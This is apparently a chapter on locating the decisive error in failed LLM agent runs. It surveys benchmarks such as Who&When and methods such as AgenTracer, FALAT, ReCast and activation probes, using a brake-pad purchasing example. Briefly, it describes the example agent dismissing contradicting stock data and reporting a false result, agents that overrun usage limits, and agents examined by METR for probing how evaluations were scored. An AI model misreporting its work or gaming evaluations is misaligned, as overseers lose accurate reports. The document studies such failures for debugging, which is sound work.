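Suppose an agent buys parts for the depot that services the truck. The agent perceives when it turns a message, document or tool result into a statement, such as "60 sets of brake pads in stock". It reasons when it works out how many more the depot needs. It decides when it chooses a supplier, fills in the order or stops. Its world model is the text in its current input plus whatever it has saved to memory.

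The boundaries between perception, reasoning and decision-making are much less clear than in a modular truck, because one network does all three, often in one sentence. If the model writes "we have 250 sets, so 150 more will do", it reports a reading and draws a conclusion at once. Researchers also draw the boundaries differently. *TRAIL* (2025) classifies a misread tool result as a reasoning error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also counts missing or wrong information in the model's input as a reasoning error, although a faulty search tool may have caused it.

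*AgentDebug* divides agents' errors into five types, which correspond only roughly to the three functions:

| Type | Example | Closest function |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent loses track of a spending limit it read earlier | World model |
| Reflection | It concludes that an order went through when the tool returned an error | Perception or reasoning |
| Planning | It plans to order parts before checking the stock | Decision |
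| Action | It plans to order 60 sets but enters 600 | Decision or control |
| System | The stock database is offline | None |

There is no separate type for perception, so a misread table has to go under another type, probably reflection. Failures to stop are also hard to classify. One practitioner in the survey described agents that solve a task and then keep calling outside services until they reach a usage limit. The model may have decided to continue, or the surrounding program may lack a rule for stopping.

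Recorded reasoning can also suggest an agent's motive if the stated reasons match the real ones, but the previous section showed that they may not. In August 2026, the research group METR investigated OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during an evaluation. METR inferred from the agents' recorded reasoning that their main motive was probably to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

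### The decisive error

Suppose the depot's manager tells the agent to bring the stock of brake pads up to 400 sets. The depot has 60, so the agent should order 340. The agent's instructions also require it to recheck the stock before ordering.

| Step | What the trace shows | Right, given the steps before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the stock table: 60 in stock, 250 used last month | Yes |
| 2 | Writes "250 sets in stock" | **No** |
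| 3 | Calculates that it needs 150 more | Yes |
| 4–7 | Compares suppliers' prices for 150 sets | Yes |
| 8 | Orders 150 sets without rechecking the stock | **No** |
| 9–11 | Logs the order, updates the budget, drafts a report | Yes |
| 12 | Opens the table again and notes that 60 in stock and 150 on order make only 210 | Yes |
| 13 | Assumes the table is out of date and reports that the depot will have 400 | **No** |

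The misreading at step 2 first becomes apparent at step 12. An engineer who searched for the first sign of trouble would start there, even though the agent did nothing wrong at that step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The steps before it stay the same, and the agent continues from the corrected step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects the mistake at step t. When there are several decisive mistakes, the researchers choose the earliest:

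t\* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

Correcting any one of steps 2, 8 or 13 would have been enough here, since even at step 13 the agent could have ordered another 190 sets. The decisive error is therefore step 2. Step 3 only propagates an earlier error, because its arithmetic (400 − 250 = 150) is correct.

The decisive error isn't always the best place for a repair. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will always read a table correctly, but a programmer can make the ordering tool reject any order that does not follow a fresh stock check. The check would give the agent a second chance to get the number right, though it could still misread the table again.

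### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models could locate decisive errors. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and none of these runs has more than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average 52 steps.

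Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, one expert identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, and noted any doubts. The three then discussed every doubtful label until they agreed, and each checked some of another's work. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run.

In the original tests, GPT-4o named the right agent at most 53.5% of the time and the right step at most 14.2% of the time. It found the agent most often when given the whole trace at once, and the step most often when shown one step at a time, with the search ending at the first apparent mistake. On the shorter runs, the whole-trace method found the right step 13% of the time, worse than the 19% expected from random guessing.

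Diagnoses that are unreliable for individual runs may still be useful in aggregate. When Zhang and colleagues combined the diagnoses from all the Magentic-One runs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That might be enough for a team deciding which agent to improve first.

### Training on replayed and planted faults

A few hundred hand-labelled failures are too few to train a good diagnostic model. *AgenTracer* creates more labelled failures by replaying failed runs with corrected steps and by inserting errors at known steps. It then uses them to train a small language model to diagnose failures directly from a trace.

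On Who&When, it found the right step in 37.3% of the shorter runs and 20.7% of the longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model without this training, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. The scores on the longer runs amount to 12 correct answers against 11. Better evidence for the method is that the performance of existing agent systems rose by 4.8% to 14.2% when the researchers fed them its diagnoses.

### Checking generated constraints

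*AgentRx* (2026) uses a language model to generate constraints that a correct run should satisfy, and software checks each one at every step. Another call to a language model then uses the log of violations to choose the critical step. For the purchasing agent, one constraint might be that any stock figure in its reasoning must match the "in stock" column, which step 2 violates. Another might be that a stock check must come just before an order, which step 8 violates. If the model generated only the second constraint, the log would point to step 8, which is the wrong step.

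The researchers also hand-labelled 115 failed runs with a critical step and a type of failure. They chose the type using a checklist, which covers whether any available tool could have done what the user wanted, and whether a failed call had badly formed inputs or the service was unreachable. These checks help engineers distinguish a model's mistake from a missing tool or an outage, each of which needs a different repair.

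### Searching the dependencies between steps

The method that Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *FALAT* tries to distinguish steps that introduce an error from steps that pass it on. A language model does all the work:

1. It describes how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps, so that the agent's own mistakes cannot influence the description.
2. It summarises the trace at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
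3. It labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
4. It keeps up to three candidates and judges whether correcting each would have led to the right answer.
5. It compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

In the brake-pad trace, step 3 builds on step 2, so the search would move back to step 2. FALAT only estimates what a correction would have done, without rerunning the agent.

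On the longer runs, FALAT had higher step accuracy than CHIEF, a rival that arranges possible causes in a graph, with both DeepSeek V3.2 (29.1% against 10.3%) and MiniMax 2.5 (25.9% against 17.0%). But Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, later got 24.1% from CHIEF with a newer DeepSeek model. A method's score therefore depends heavily on the model that runs it.

The evidence that dependencies explain FALAT's advantage is also thin. In a test with GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the labels between steps lowered FALAT's accuracy on the longer runs from 22.2% to 18.8%, a difference of about two runs. If an answer within five steps of the labeled step counts as correct, FALAT scored between 43.1% and 53.4%, depending on the model. GPT-4o had already scored 43.1% by that measure in the original study by reading the whole trace.

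### Reading a model's hidden states

Other methods have a language model read the trace and score each step from the model's activations rather than its written output. This model is usually not the one that ran the agent, so its activations show how it represents the recorded text and give no information about the agent beyond what the trace contains.

ReCast uses the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to read each run. Jin and colleagues selected the layers whose activations best separated decisive steps from others, and measured how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network trained on about 2,500 successful and failed runs then ranks the steps. ReCast found the decisive step in 45.4% of the shorter Who&When runs and 33.3% of the longer ones.

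ReCast scored 91.4% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Who&When Pro also seems easier than the original benchmark, since GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted one step at a time, scored 63.6% on it and 32.0% on the original's shorter runs. A team with a new kind of agent should expect scores nearer the lower ones, unless it can train on its own labelled failures.

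The steps after an error often look worse than the error itself because they contain failed retries and error messages. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) correct for this with a method called SOAP. It passes part of a later step's score back to the steps it depends on, using the reader model's attention weights to measure how strongly each step draws on earlier ones. This raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the shorter runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the longer ones. SOAP learns from failures without step labels, although the researchers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

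Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of seven small models to test whether models contain the right answer even when they give a wrong one. On the shorter runs, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 14.3% with the best prompting method, while a probe on the same model scored 47.6%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The probe results alone do not justify that name. The probes were trained on labelled failures, which the prompted models had not seen. In the shorter runs, the decisive error comes on average at about the fourth step of nine, so a probe could gain some accuracy by learning where errors usually occur. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers identified attention heads that tended to focus on the failing step, then used the step those heads picked out to influence the heads that shape the answer. The smallest model's accuracy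 rose from 23.8% to 38.1%, so its activations had contained usable information that was not reflected in its answers. The researchers still needed labelled runs to choose the first group of heads.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, instead compare a model's output probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. They score an action a in situation s as

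A(s, a) = β log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ],

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the earlier version and β is a positive constant. A negative score means that training made the action less likely, which suggests it was a poor choice. On Who&When, this came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically to diagnose failures.

### The best results so far

The highest scores on Who&When now come from simply asking a recent general model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five such models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the shorter runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the longer ones.

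| Method | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| *AgenTracer* | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| FALAT, best model for each set | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Probe on Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Best directly prompted model (2026) | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The order of the last five rows is uncertain. SOAP was tested on half of the runs. The percentages for directly prompted models fit 33 correct answers out of 63 and 11 out of 28. The second sample is so small that the true rate on longer runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 59%. Each figure in the last row is the best of five, which favours a lucky result. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on its answers.

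General models have improved since GPT-4o, and specialised methods make much smaller models competitive with them. But no method in the table finds the labelled step in even half of the longer runs. Naming the agent is easier, and Claude Opus 5 named it correctly in 82.1% of those runs.

### Several steps may be sufficient

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. The formal definition selects the earliest sufficient correction, but Zhang and colleagues also describe their experts as looking for the most severe mistakes, which can occur at a different step. In the brake-pad trace, an expert might well consider step 13 the worst mistake because the agent had the right figures and dismissed them. A method that followed the definition and selected step 2 would then be marked wrong.

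Definitions also vary between studies. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that could be replaced with one that leads to success, whether or not the original step was a mistake. By that definition, the root cause of the brake-pad failure could be step 1, because if the agent had requested only the "in stock" column, it could not have confused the two figures. Other failures need more than one correction. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the answer as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, but Who&When labels only one step per run.

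### Experts disagree

The experts who labelled the Who&When dataset were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they still disagreed about some of these when they compared opinions. They reached a consensus through discussion, but the published procedure does not include rerunning any failures to test it. If one label in five were wrong, a method that always found the real decisive error would score only 80%.

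A second team could label the same runs without seeing the first team's labels. How often the two teams chose the same step would give engineers a more realistic target than 100%.

### Reruns give different results

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* points out that the same input can produce different outputs. Rerunning an agent once with a corrected step therefore does little to settle a disagreement over which step caused the failure, just as one replay of the truck's collision proves little. If the purchasing agent succeeds in only 80% of reruns with step 2 corrected, a single rerun would wrongly suggest that step 2 wasn't the cause one time in five.

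*Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when it continues from a given point in a failed run with how often it fails when it starts again from the beginning. If an agent fails 10% of the time from the beginning and 80% of the time after step 2, something in the first two steps made failure much more likely. If it also fails 80% of the time from the beginning, the cause may be the difficulty of the task rather than any particular step.

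*REFLECT* uses reruns to improve its diagnosis. It proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a correction designed for that fault, and, if the run then succeeds, uses that as evidence in its final diagnosis.

Diagnoses also vary between attempts. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna diagnose the longer Who&When runs three times, giving it the whole trace each time. Its accuracy averaged 18.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between competing methods.

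Testing every step this way, with 50 corrected reruns for each of the purchasing agent's 13 steps, would take 650 reruns, plus more without corrections for comparison. Zhu and colleagues reduce the number by finding a successful run of the same task and testing only the steps where the failed run differs from it. Engineers also need a safe place to run the tests, because some actions are irreversible. The depot would have to simulate its suppliers, or each rerun could place another real order for brake pads.
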